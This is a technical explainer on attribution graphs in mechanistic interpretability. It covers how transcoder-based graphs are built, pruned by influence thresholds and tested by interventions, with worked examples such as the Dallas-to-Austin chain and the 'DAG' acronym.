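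Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. For example, the line $2x - 1$ touches the curve $x^2$ at $x = 1$, where both equal 1, but at $x = 3$ the line gives 5 and the curve gives 9. Similarly, if a user changed "Dallas" to "Oakland" but kept the error terms from the Dallas run, the local model would generally no longer match the original. Only experiments can test whether the local model responds to changes as the original does, a property called mechanistic faithfulness.

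### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model, with four types of node:

- **Embedding nodes** stand for the tokens of the prompt, one for each.
- **Feature nodes** stand for active features. A feature that is active on two words has two nodes.
- **Error nodes** stand for the error terms, one for each layer and token. They have no incoming edges, because the error is a recorded vector with no explanation in terms of features. Tracing stops there.
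- **Output nodes** stand for the logits of likely next tokens.

An 11-token prompt in a 26-layer model gives 11 embedding nodes and 286 error nodes, besides the feature nodes. The OpenMOSS graphs have a fifth type of node, for attention, as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains.

An edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another. From a source feature $s$ to a target $t$, it is

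$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (\text{dec}_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_\ell\, \text{enc}_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\text{dec}_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $\text{enc}_t$ is the target's detecting direction. The matrix $J_\ell$ combines all the linear routes from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. If the two features are on the same word and no attention is involved, then apart from the frozen rescaling, the weight is the dot product from Dunefsky and colleagues, summed over the layers the source writes to before the target.

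Information moves between words only through attention. Suppose a feature on the word "Digital" has an activation of 2.5, and at the last token of the prompt an attention head gives "Digital" a weight of 0.6. If the vector the head copies per unit of activation has a dot product of 1 with the target's detecting direction, the edge from the feature to the target is $2.5 \times 0.6 \times 1 = 1.5$.

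The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the value that the encoder computes before JumpReLU decides whether the feature is on:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

This works because the residual stream is a sum of embeddings, feature contributions and errors, including whatever attention has copied from other words. The encoder takes the dot product of this sum with the target's detecting direction, which equals the sum of each part's dot product with that direction. Embedding and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so their edges are just the weight. Some transcoders, including those for Qwen3, also add a learned constant.

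Software finds all the edges into a target with a single backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients during training. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of active features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so people look at a pruned graph that keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

### Why an edge is not the effect of removing it

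Suppose the target of the 1.5 edge also receives −0.8 from another feature and 0.3 from an error node. Its pre-activation is

$$1.5 - 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.0$$

With a threshold of zero, the feature has an activation of 1.0. Removing the first source lowers the pre-activation by 1.5, to −0.5, which turns the feature off. Its activation therefore falls by only 1.0, from 1.0 to 0.

The same discrepancy affects whatever the feature feeds into. If each unit of the feature's activation adds 2 to the answer's logit, removing the source lowers the logit by 2 along this path, but multiplying the edge by that weight gives 3.

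The effect of a smaller change may match the edge's value. Halving the first source lowers the target by 0.75, from 1.0 to 0.25. But JumpReLU thresholds are usually above zero. With a threshold of 0.4, the same change would turn the target off, so its activation would fall by 1.0 instead of the 0.75 implied by the edge.

Hanna and Ameisen describe the edge values as exact, given the frozen attention and divisors. The edge values explain exactly how the target reached its present value, but they correctly predict the effect of an edit, even in the local model, only while every feature along the way stays on the same side of its threshold.

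### Reading the acronym graph

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answer. "DAG" is also a single token for this model (technically "dag", after a special token that switches on capitals), so the model has to choose all three letters in one step.

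The graph has three main routes to the answer. Features on the word "Digital" promote features for saying D as the first letter, those on "Analytics" promote features for saying A as the second, and those on "Group" promote features for saying G as the third. These letter features, some of which already combine two letters ("say DA_"), promote a "say DAG" feature and the answer itself. Each word's features also have a direct edge to the answer, through attention alone. Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one, also promote the answer.

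"National" contributes almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where the attention heads attend, which the graph can't show because attention is frozen. A simpler possibility is that the N is already in the prompt, so the model needs little more from that word. The graph alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Each box in the published diagram is a supernode, which is one or more features that the researchers treat as a unit. For example, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different capitalizations and contexts. The researchers group them because only the word's initial D matters for this prompt and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. The "say D_" supernode contains six features and "say _A" only one.

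*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) links to a graph of the Dallas example for Gemma-2-2B. Its "Texas" supernode consists of six features in layers 4 to 20, all on the word "Dallas". Ablating only one of these features does not test the whole group.

Researchers build these groups by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They group features that promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction, and they accept that the result is somewhat subjective. In a graph about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". A supernode's label may therefore describe some of its features poorly.

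The diagram is also simple partly because the researchers choose only a handful of groups of nodes to show. Even after pruning, a graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the answer the chosen groups account for, because their diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is a math problem. So the acronym diagram supports the claim that these routes exist in the local model, but not that they are enough to produce "DAG".

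### Circuit-tracer and the choice of transcoder

Neuronpedia's graph page uses a tracing library called circuit-tracer, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed in a fellowship program at Anthropic. The user provides a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt. By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. It can also trace the difference between two logits, such as "Austin" minus "Sacramento", which leaves out whatever promotes both cities equally.

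Hanna and Ameisen limited their graphs to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, the library's default, to save memory. Tracing a prompt took from a few seconds on Qwen3-0.6B to a minute or two on Qwen3-14B. A free online GPU is enough to trace prompts on Gemma-2-2B.

The choice of transcoder depends largely on the model. PyPI lists these for version 0.5.0 of the library:

| Model | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
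|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Yes | Yes (426,000 or 2.5 million features) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Yes | No |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | No |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No | Yes |

The library also accepts transcoders from other sources, though users may have to write some code to load them. Zhuo and colleagues published the weights of their cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open library for training new ones.

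Cross-layer transcoders produce simpler graphs than per-layer ones. On one analogy about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Much of the difference comes from similar features repeating across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaced them all with features in layer 1 that write to many later layers. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model does strengthen "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the shorter graph doesn't show this.

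The drawback of a cross-layer transcoder is its size. In a model with 26 layers, such as Gemma-2-2B, it needs 351 decoder matrices, while per-layer transcoders need 26. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for this model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a common data-center GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version and 5 million features, they estimate about 3,800 hours.

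*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) compares transcoders using results from several laboratories on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. Cross-layer transcoders generally produced better graphs than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic. The measure was how much of the graph's influence avoids error nodes. The report also covers a design that needs less compute, which adds a direct linear connection to each per-layer transcoder. On GPT-2, this reduced reconstruction error without improving the graphs, so a low error doesn't guarantee a good graph.

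Per-layer transcoders can also reveal intermediate steps. Hanna and Ameisen used them to build an attribution graph for Qwen3-14B on a prompt ending "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model continues with "an". The graph contained features for "accountant", a word the model had not yet written, and these fed into features that promote "an".

Where both kinds of transcoder exist, as for Gemma-2-2B, a user can build the graph once with each. A "Texas" step that appears in both graphs is less likely to be an artifact of one transcoder design. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods, because both transcoders are trained to reproduce the same MLP outputs using few features.

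## Pruning an attribution graph: what the threshold keeps and discards

Readers almost never see a whole attribution graph. With default settings, Ameisen and colleagues keep only about one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges before interpreting the graph. They choose what to cut by influence alone, which adds up the strength of every path from a node to the output, regardless of whether the path raises or lowers that output.

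### From edges to influence

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$.
3. Add up the paths of every length. $A$ contains the one-step paths, $A^2$ the two-step paths, and so on:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

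4. Compute each node's influence on the output tokens, weighting each token $o$ by its probability $p_o$: $\;\text{influence}(s) = \sum_o p_o B_{os}$.
5. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the top ones, up to about 80% of the total.
6. Score each remaining edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the top edges, up to about 98% of the total.

A small example graph for the Dallas prompt has "Austin" as its only output token. The "Austin" logit gets 60% of its input from a "say Austin" feature, 30% from a "Texas" feature and 10% from an error node. "Say Austin" gets 50% from "Texas", 40% from a "capital" feature and 10% from the error node. "Texas" gets 80% from the token "Dallas", and the "capital" feature gets 90% from the token "capital". The error node supplies the rest of the input to these two features.

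| Node | Sum over paths to "Austin" | Influence | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Say Austin" feature | 0.6 | 0.600 | 25% |
| "Texas" feature | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.600 | 49% |
| "Dallas" token | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.480 | 69% |
| Error node | 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.24 | 0.304 | 81% |
| "Capital" feature | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.240 | 91% |
| "Capital" token | 0.9 × 0.24 | 0.216 | 100% |

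With an 80% threshold, the cutoff falls at the error node. The pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues drops this node because it would take the total past 80%. According to its PyPI description, the circuit-tracer library keeps nodes until the total reaches at least 80%, which would include the error node. Both rules discard the "capital" feature and its token, leaving a chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". That chain doesn't explain why the model names Austin rather than Houston. In Lin's experiment on Gemma-2-2B, steering the "capital" group down changed the answer to "Texas", so a reader of the pruned graph could miss a step that affects the answer.

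The library has the same defaults, 0.8 and 0.98. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

The ranking has some experimental support. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in turn and measured the KL divergence from the normal output. A feature's influence predicted this divergence better than its direct edge to the output did, and both were better predictors than its activation.

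### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the fraction of nodes' inputs that come from features or tokens, weighting each node by its influence. It defines replacement as the fraction of paths from the prompt to the output that pass only through features.

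In the Dallas graph, the weights are 1 for the "Austin" logit, 0.6 for "say Austin", 0.6 for "Texas" and 0.24 for the "capital" feature:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.24 \times 0.9}{1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.24} = 0.88$$

Every path starts at a token or an error node, and the influences of these nodes add up to 1. The replacement score is the tokens' share, 0.480 + 0.216, or about 0.70. Pruned nodes count as errors, so removing the "capital" feature and its token lowers completeness to 0.76 and replacement to 0.48.

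Replacement is the stricter score because one error anywhere on a path disqualifies the whole path. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The longer paths in per-layer graphs could account for most of the gap in replacement scores. In the capitals analogy, paths average 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. If 80% of the input at each step is free of errors, about 60% of the influence along 2.3 steps is also free of errors ($0.8^{2.3}$). With 78% and 3.7 steps, the figure is 40%. These estimates are close to the reported replacement scores, although they combine completeness scores from one prompt with path lengths from another.

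Ameisen and colleagues also pruned the graph for another acronym prompt at four thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node.

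The completeness score of 0.70 is calculated from the graph, not by running the model with only the 55 nodes, so it doesn't mean that those nodes produce 70% of the model's behavior.

When a user builds a subgraph, Neuronpedia uses the same two names for slightly different scores. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), these scores count only features that the user has grouped. A low subgraph score may mean that the user left features out, even if the transcoder reconstructs the model well.

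### Equal nodes and cancelling edges

Suppose one node holds 60% of the total influence and twenty others hold 2% each. An 80% threshold keeps the large node and ten of the twenty. Because the twenty are tied, which ten survive depends on how the software sorts them, not on the model. If all twenty are "Texas" features, the reader sees a Texas group with half its true influence. If they have different roles, the reader may miss some of those roles. Pruned nodes can still be important, since the ten discarded here together hold 20% of the influence.

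Exact ties are probably rare in real graphs, but near-ties cause a similar problem. A feature with 2.01% can survive while one with 1.99% is removed, and rewording the prompt slightly might reverse that result. In the edge step, the pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues avoids splitting exact ties by keeping every edge that scores at least as high as the last one needed to reach the threshold.

**Cancelling edges.** Suppose that a feature receives +5 from one source, −5 from a second and +2 from a third. Its pre-activation is 2. The first two sources cancel, so the feature would have the same value without them. But after step 2, each of them accounts for 42% of the input, and the third accounts for 17%. If a strict edge threshold removes the weakest of the three, the remaining edges add up to zero, and the reader cannot tell why the feature is active.

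The high scores for the cancelling pair are partly justified, because each source matters if the other stays in place. Removing only the −5 source would raise the pre-activation to 7, and removing only the +5 source would turn the feature off. However, a reader who concludes that the +5 source activates the feature has overlooked the −5 source that cancels it.

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. The first source would then get 71% of the input and the third 29%. This restores some weight to the third source but hides the inhibition completely.

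Opposite effects cancel within an edge but not across paths through separate features. An edge sums all the linear routes between two nodes, with their signs, so a source that contributes +5 by one route and −5 by another gets an edge of zero. If the same two effects pass through separate features, the algorithm takes their absolute values before adding them, and the source ranks high. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measured cancellation as the total size of all contributions divided by their net effect. In three networks trained from different random seeds, this ratio was roughly three times as large for whole paths as for single edges. The ratio could differ in attribution graphs, but influence is also a sum over paths, so it can be inflated in the same way.

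Merging nodes has the opposite effect. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for image generators and combined each feature's edges across all positions in the image. They note that this can hide cancellations between positions. Something similar can happen when researchers score a pruned graph. Lindsey and colleagues add each removed node's contribution to the error node at the same layer and token before they take absolute values. If two features removed from the same layer and token contribute +5 and −5 to the same target, their contributions sum to zero and are missing from both the graph and the error count.

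### What the slider changes

A browser user can change the node threshold while viewing the graph. According to Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, graph files can store an influence value for each node, which the site uses for what it calls dynamic pruning. The slider therefore shows or hides nodes without tracing the prompt again. In circuit-tracer, according to Hanna and colleagues, the user first prunes the graph to create the files, then can prune it further with the filter in the interface. The filter cannot restore nodes already pruned from the file, or features beyond the 7,500 that the library traces by default.

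Still, moving the slider can change the explanation. In the Dallas example, the graph at 0.8 looks like simple recall, in which the city leads to the state and the state to the answer. When the same run is graphed at 0.95, the "capital" feature reappears, and the model seems to combine two pieces of information.

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) tested how much the choice of thresholds matters by pruning each graph with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. The graphs came from short factual prompts, 50 for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two versions of a graph shared only about a third of their combined edges (0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama). Parekh chose combinations that disagree, such as strict for nodes and loose for edges, so a user who moves one slider a little will see more overlap. But even when both thresholds were tightened together, only 2.5% of the edges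 in the loosest version remained in the strictest.

Parekh proposes keeping only the edges that appear in every version. To test this, Parekh took activations from a prompt with a different answer and patched them into the nodes of such a consensus graph. This shifted the output towards the other answer 57% as much as patching every node that appeared in any version. Patching the same number of random nodes gave 20%, and patching nodes matched for influence gave about 5%. The last result is odd, because the matched nodes should have beaten the random ones if influence tracked importance well. With 20 prompts, it may be a quirk of the matching, but it is a reason not to treat the ranking as a measurement of causal effect.

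Agreement between thresholds is also limited evidence, because every version is pruned from the same graph. A pair of edges whose effects cancel, or a mislabeled feature, can remain at every threshold.

The number of nodes left after pruning does not reliably indicate how simple a mechanism is. An 80% threshold keeps 80 of 100 nodes if they all have equal influence, but may keep only one if that node has 80% of the influence. The count reflects how evenly influence is spread, and a single remaining node could be a feature whose own computation is complicated. The same thresholds can also simplify graphs by very different amounts. With thresholds of 80% and 98%, Mazur and colleagues reduced the number of nodes 2.4-fold in their image model, while Ameisen and colleagues reduced it about tenfold. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Mazur and colleagues had already merged positions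 and keep all error nodes.

### Sparser training or harder pruning

Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training the transcoder to use fewer features. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues tested this approach against pruning. They took transcoders with the same design but different numbers of active features, pruned the resulting graphs by different amounts, and compared the replacement scores of graphs with the same final size.

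For a graph of a given size, training the transcoder for sparsity and then pruning moderately gave higher replacement scores than relying on training alone or pruning too heavily. By one estimate, the transcoder should have about 5 to 10 times as many active features per token as the researcher wants in the final graph, so someone who wants 20 would train for 100 to 200 before pruning. Pruning may help because it can keep the features that matter for a single answer, whereas training has to favor features that are useful across all kinds of text. A higher replacement score doesn't establish that the graph is closer to how the original model works.

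### From ACDC to pruning features

Thresholds were already a problem in ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. ACDC searches for a circuit of attention heads and MLPs by working backward from the output, patching one connection at a time. If patching a connection changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes that connection.

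ACDC's threshold is a limit on the measured effect of one connection, while an attribution graph's threshold is a share of a calculated total. The difference matters when many small contributions add up. Suppose twenty connections each add 0.02 to the answer's margin, and ACDC's threshold is 0.03. ACDC removes all twenty, one after another, and the margin falls by 0.4. An influence threshold of 80% would keep some of them unless larger nodes already made up the 80%. ACDC's result also depends on the order in which it tests connections. If either of two connections is enough to produce the answer, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

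Testing each connection takes a separate run of the model, so later methods estimated all the effects at once from gradients, which is faster but less accurate. Other methods apply the threshold to the performance of the whole circuit. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) describes the goal as finding the smallest circuit $C$ whose performance $\phi(C)$ is at least $\theta$. Influence pruning doesn't require a minimum performance, so a graph that keeps 80% of the influence may not be able to produce the answer by itself.

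In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (April 2026), Chen, He and Mesgarani compared five ways of choosing cross-layer transcoder features. They used Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B on the John-and-Mary task and a task about documentation in code. For each prompt, they kept between 50 and 800 features and measured the KL divergence between the original model's output and that of the replacement model with only those features. The table gives the results for Llama on the John-and-Mary task. Lower values are better.

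| How features are ranked | 50 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|
| By activation | 1.59 | 1.32 |
| By patching one feature at a time, as in ACDC | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| By relevance propagation | 1.32 | 0.87 |
| By gradient estimate | 1.33 | 0.85 |
| By gradient estimate and interactions between pairs | 1.22 | 0.85 |

The gradient estimate is the change in a feature's activation between the normal prompt and an altered one, multiplied by the output's sensitivity to what the feature writes. With 50 features, the differences among the last four methods are small compared with the variation between prompts (standard deviation about 0.6). With 200 features, patching one at a time clearly performs worse.

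It falls behind because most features had no effect when changed one at a time. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect, so the ranking beyond those was practically random. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and compensation by other features. Some features may instead have had no effect because they were active on a word before the altered name. Their activation there is the same on both prompts, so swapping it changes nothing.

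The case for pruning is still strong, because 100 features chosen by the gradient estimate matched about 4,000 chosen at random from the active features. But even the best 200-feature circuits recovered only 43% of Llama's preference for the right name and 55% of Gemma's. Chen and colleagues consider circuits of 400 or more features too large for people to understand, so a readable circuit may have to leave out much of the behavior. Their five methods don't include the influence ranking that circuit-tracer uses, so we can't tell from their comparison how that ranking would perform.

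The last method in the table is meant to keep features that matter mainly in combination. It measures how much more a pair of features recovers than the sum of what each recovers alone. One feature in Llama responds to words that begin with "J" and fell just below the cutoff when ranked by itself. Paired with a later feature for given names, it recovered more than that sum, so the method kept it. Paired with a feature for the name "Jacob", it recovered less, probably because the two carry overlapping information. A feature's importance depends on which other features remain in the graph, so no single ranking of individual nodes can fully capture it.

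## Testing an attribution graph by intervention

Lin used three edits on Neuronpedia to test the proposed chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". The features in such a test belong to the transcoder, but the answer comes from the original model, here Gemma-2-2B. For this reason, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats a graph as a hypothesis that becomes a finding once someone intervenes.

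| Edit | New answer | Answers that would fit the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the "capital" group | Texas | The state, or anything that isn't a capital |
| Suppress the "Texas" group | Albany | Any capital except Austin |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento | Sacramento |

Lin's verdict of strong evidence but no proof seems about right for the three results together, but they differ in strength. "Sacramento" is the most informative, because only one answer fits. "Albany" is weaker, since 49 state capitals would have fit and the hypothesis doesn't explain why the model produced New York's. The "Texas" result may be partly due to that token already being likely. On a similar prompt, Hanna and colleagues found that "Texas" was already the fourth most likely next token at 4%, behind "Austin" (44%), "not" and "the". Anything that suppresses "Austin" brings "Texas" closer to the top.

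The California result has a weakness too. Lin advises users to look for such a feature in the later layers, and a late feature may promote "Sacramento" directly, without the "capital" group. A user could check this by adding the California feature while suppressing the "capital" group. If the hypothesis is right, the model should stop answering "Sacramento".

None of the three results rules out a second route to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the same prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku and concluded that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a graph for the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They sometimes had to inject features more strongly when the place was not a U.S. state.

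Hanna and colleagues repeated the California swap in Gemma-2-2B and published the settings. They multiplied the Texas features on the word "Dallas" by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original activation. "Sacramento" rose to 30%, and "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%.

A single swap has no control group. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) added one by asking Gemma-2-2B about a city in each of the other 49 states and trying to make it answer "Austin".

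| Texas-related features amplified | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Groups labeled by people | 38 |
| Groups labeled by an automatic method | 40 |
| Random features, matched in number and layer | 0 |
| Features with the most influence in the graph, ignoring labels | 6 |

The labels therefore contain information that influence alone does not. In three of the four kinds of question that Birardi and Paulo studied, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled features did, but they almost never produced the intended new one.

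Birardi and Paulo tried up to seven combinations of city, state and capital features for each swap and searched for a better strength when the default failed. They also searched over strengths for the random features, so the search can't explain the gap. But some combinations include features such as "say Austin", and strengthening those can force the answer without testing the Texas step. Success also varied by subject, with 73% of swaps working across all pairs of states but only 19% for questions about painters' first names.

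### Editing a feature that writes to many layers

A cross-layer feature writes to several MLP outputs, so its effect is easy to count twice. Suppose a feature adds 4 units along some direction at layer 2 and 2 units at layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 may add its 2 units only because its input includes the 4 units from layer 2. If a user subtracts the feature's contribution at both layers while the model runs, layer 3 loses 2 units because its input has changed and another 2 because of the subtraction, which leaves its contribution at −2 instead of 0.

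Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They take the MLP outputs from the unedited run, change the feature's contribution to each output within a chosen range of layers, and hold the outputs at those values. In the example, layer 3 then loses exactly 2 units. After that range, the MLPs respond normally, while attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

The range must end before the last layer, because an edit that fixed every MLP output would leave no response to observe. Within the range, MLP outputs don't respond to the edit's effects. If the range runs from layer 1 to layer 5, for example, the edit may lower a feature in layer 3, but the MLP outputs in layers 4 and 5 won't respond to that change.

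Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond. The software recomputes them layer by layer, then puts the resulting state back into the model. This includes knock-on effects, but the transcoder calculates them, so inside the range the test partly compares the replacement model with itself. Errors can also build up as the software repeatedly converts activations to features and back. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking graphs, whereas Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default in the circuit-tracer library. The library also offers direct-effects patching, which blocks knock-on effects through other features.

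### Direct edges and knock-on effects

When attention is frozen, some of a graph's predictions can hardly fail. An edge is proportional to its source's activation. If a user multiplies the activation of source $s$ by a steering factor $M$, then, leaving aside the model's rescaling steps, the pre-activation of target $t$ changes by

$$\Delta h_t = (M - 1)\,A_{s \to t}$$

With an edge of 1.5 and a factor of −1, the source's contribution goes from 1.5 to −1.5, so the target's pre-activation falls by 3. The experiment repeats the arithmetic that produced the edge, so it would "confirm" the edge even if the original model worked quite differently. Ameisen and colleagues say that agreement is guaranteed if the range ends at the target's layer, and nearly guaranteed otherwise.

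Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the answer. Inhibiting A lowers B "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, so the real test is whether C and the answer also fall. The original model has an MLP instead of feature B. When B drops, the residual stream contains less of the pattern that B detects, but the model's own weights determine whether the MLP then writes less of what B writes. If it doesn't, C and the answer may not fall.

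This distinction affects how strong the evidence from the tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku is. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, which is almost automatic for a direct edge. The model also named other state capitals, which is more informative. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group made it give answers that weren't capitals. Lindsey and colleagues consider such output changes the most important evidence because they are easy to interpret and the choice of patching method can't guarantee them.

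A prediction about a knock-on effect can fail either because the effect doesn't exist in the original model or because something missing from the graph, possibly attention, outweighs it. Birardi and Paulo let attention respond to their edits, so their successful swaps are stronger evidence than they would be if attention had been frozen.

### Changing the digits in 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it answered 95. In the graph, some features work out the last digit, while others estimate the size of the sum. A "_6 + _9" feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes sums ending in 5. A separate path produces "sum ~92", meaning a total of about 92, and the two paths together single out 95.

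The researchers set each group in turn to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing "_6", the group for a first number ending in 6, weakened the features for the last digit but left the "sum ~92" features mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing the groups for the approximate size of the two numbers weakened the estimate but spared the last digit. This is good evidence for two partly separate paths, since an edit that simply damaged the model's arithmetic would probably have disturbed both.

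Both answers, 98 and 91, keep the 9 in the tens place, as the graph implies they should. One possible explanation of their final digits fits only the 98. Without the 6, the model might be adding 9 to itself, which gives 18 and hence a last digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should make it add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise taking "such numerology" with a grain of salt. If each wrong final digit were equally likely, a false rule would still have a 21% chance of getting at least one of the two digits right.

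Lindsey and colleagues report a better test of the digit features. The "_6 + _9" feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. The feature makes sense there if the model adds the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with a "_9 + _9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. The expected digit follows from the injected feature's label, so the test doesn't require interpreting a negative amount of "6". The feature's direct effect on the answer was weak, and most of the change came through later features, so the experiment also tests indirect effects.

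### Agreement across many features

A user can't judge from individual cases how often a graph's predictions hold, so Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the relative change in each later feature. The size of these changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. Few pairs of features had high influence but no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

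This supports using influence to decide which experiments to run, but it is weaker as a test of the graph. Influence ignores signs, so the comparison can't detect when a feature has an inhibitory effect that the graph shows as excitatory. The edits also covered three layers, starting with the feature's own, and direct effects within those layers are guaranteed to agree with the graph, so the correlation for knock-on effects alone could be lower.

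A broader test makes the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compares the resulting changes at each later layer. One layer on, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. The normalized squared error was about 0.4. The two numbers fit together, because changes of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have an error of

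$$2\,(1 - 0.8) = 0.4$$

So one layer on, the models respond by roughly the same amount but in directions about 37 degrees apart.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the predictions as reasonably good a few layers after an edit and much worse many layers after it. The sizes of the changes diverge more than their directions, and per-layer transcoders had similar cosines. In the Dallas example, the "Texas" group for Gemma-2-2B begins in layer 4 of 26, so an edit there is many layers from the answer. If agreement declines similarly in that model, agreement one layer after the edit gives little assurance about the answer, and the user needs to test the whole chain.

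### Strengths, groups and layer ranges

Most of these experiments scale a feature by a nonzero factor. Relative to the original run, a factor of 0 subtracts the feature's contribution once, a factor of −1 subtracts it twice, and a factor of −5 subtracts it six times. Negative factors, like negative steering strengths, push a feature to values that no prompt could produce.

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of factors "somewhat ad-hoc" and say that they often need negative values to change the output. They explain that an intervention captures only part of a mechanism, even if the graph is right. Constrained patching stops at a chosen layer, so it can miss some of the feature's effect. Several features may also share one role, so the researchers edit them in groups. These groups need different factors because they differ in number of features and edge strength. In the acronym example,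 suppressing the single-feature "say _A" group had little effect on "DAG" at a factor of −1 but a visible effect at −5.

These reasons are plausible, but trying stronger factors, larger groups and other layer ranges can also make a wrong hypothesis appear correct. Ameisen and colleagues report the layer range with the largest effect on the answer, and they call their validation "very coarse". It mostly checks whether groups of features affect each other and the answer in the expected direction. Also reporting the result with the features set to zero would at least show how much the effect depends on using a stronger factor.

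The layer range can also be part of the test. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mainly through groups in layer 13 and beyond. Their effect on the answer should therefore level off as the end of the range approaches layer 13, then shrink once the range covers the later groups, because constrained patching prevents those groups from responding. Testing this prediction requires plotting the effect across all the ranges, since the largest effect alone can't contradict it.

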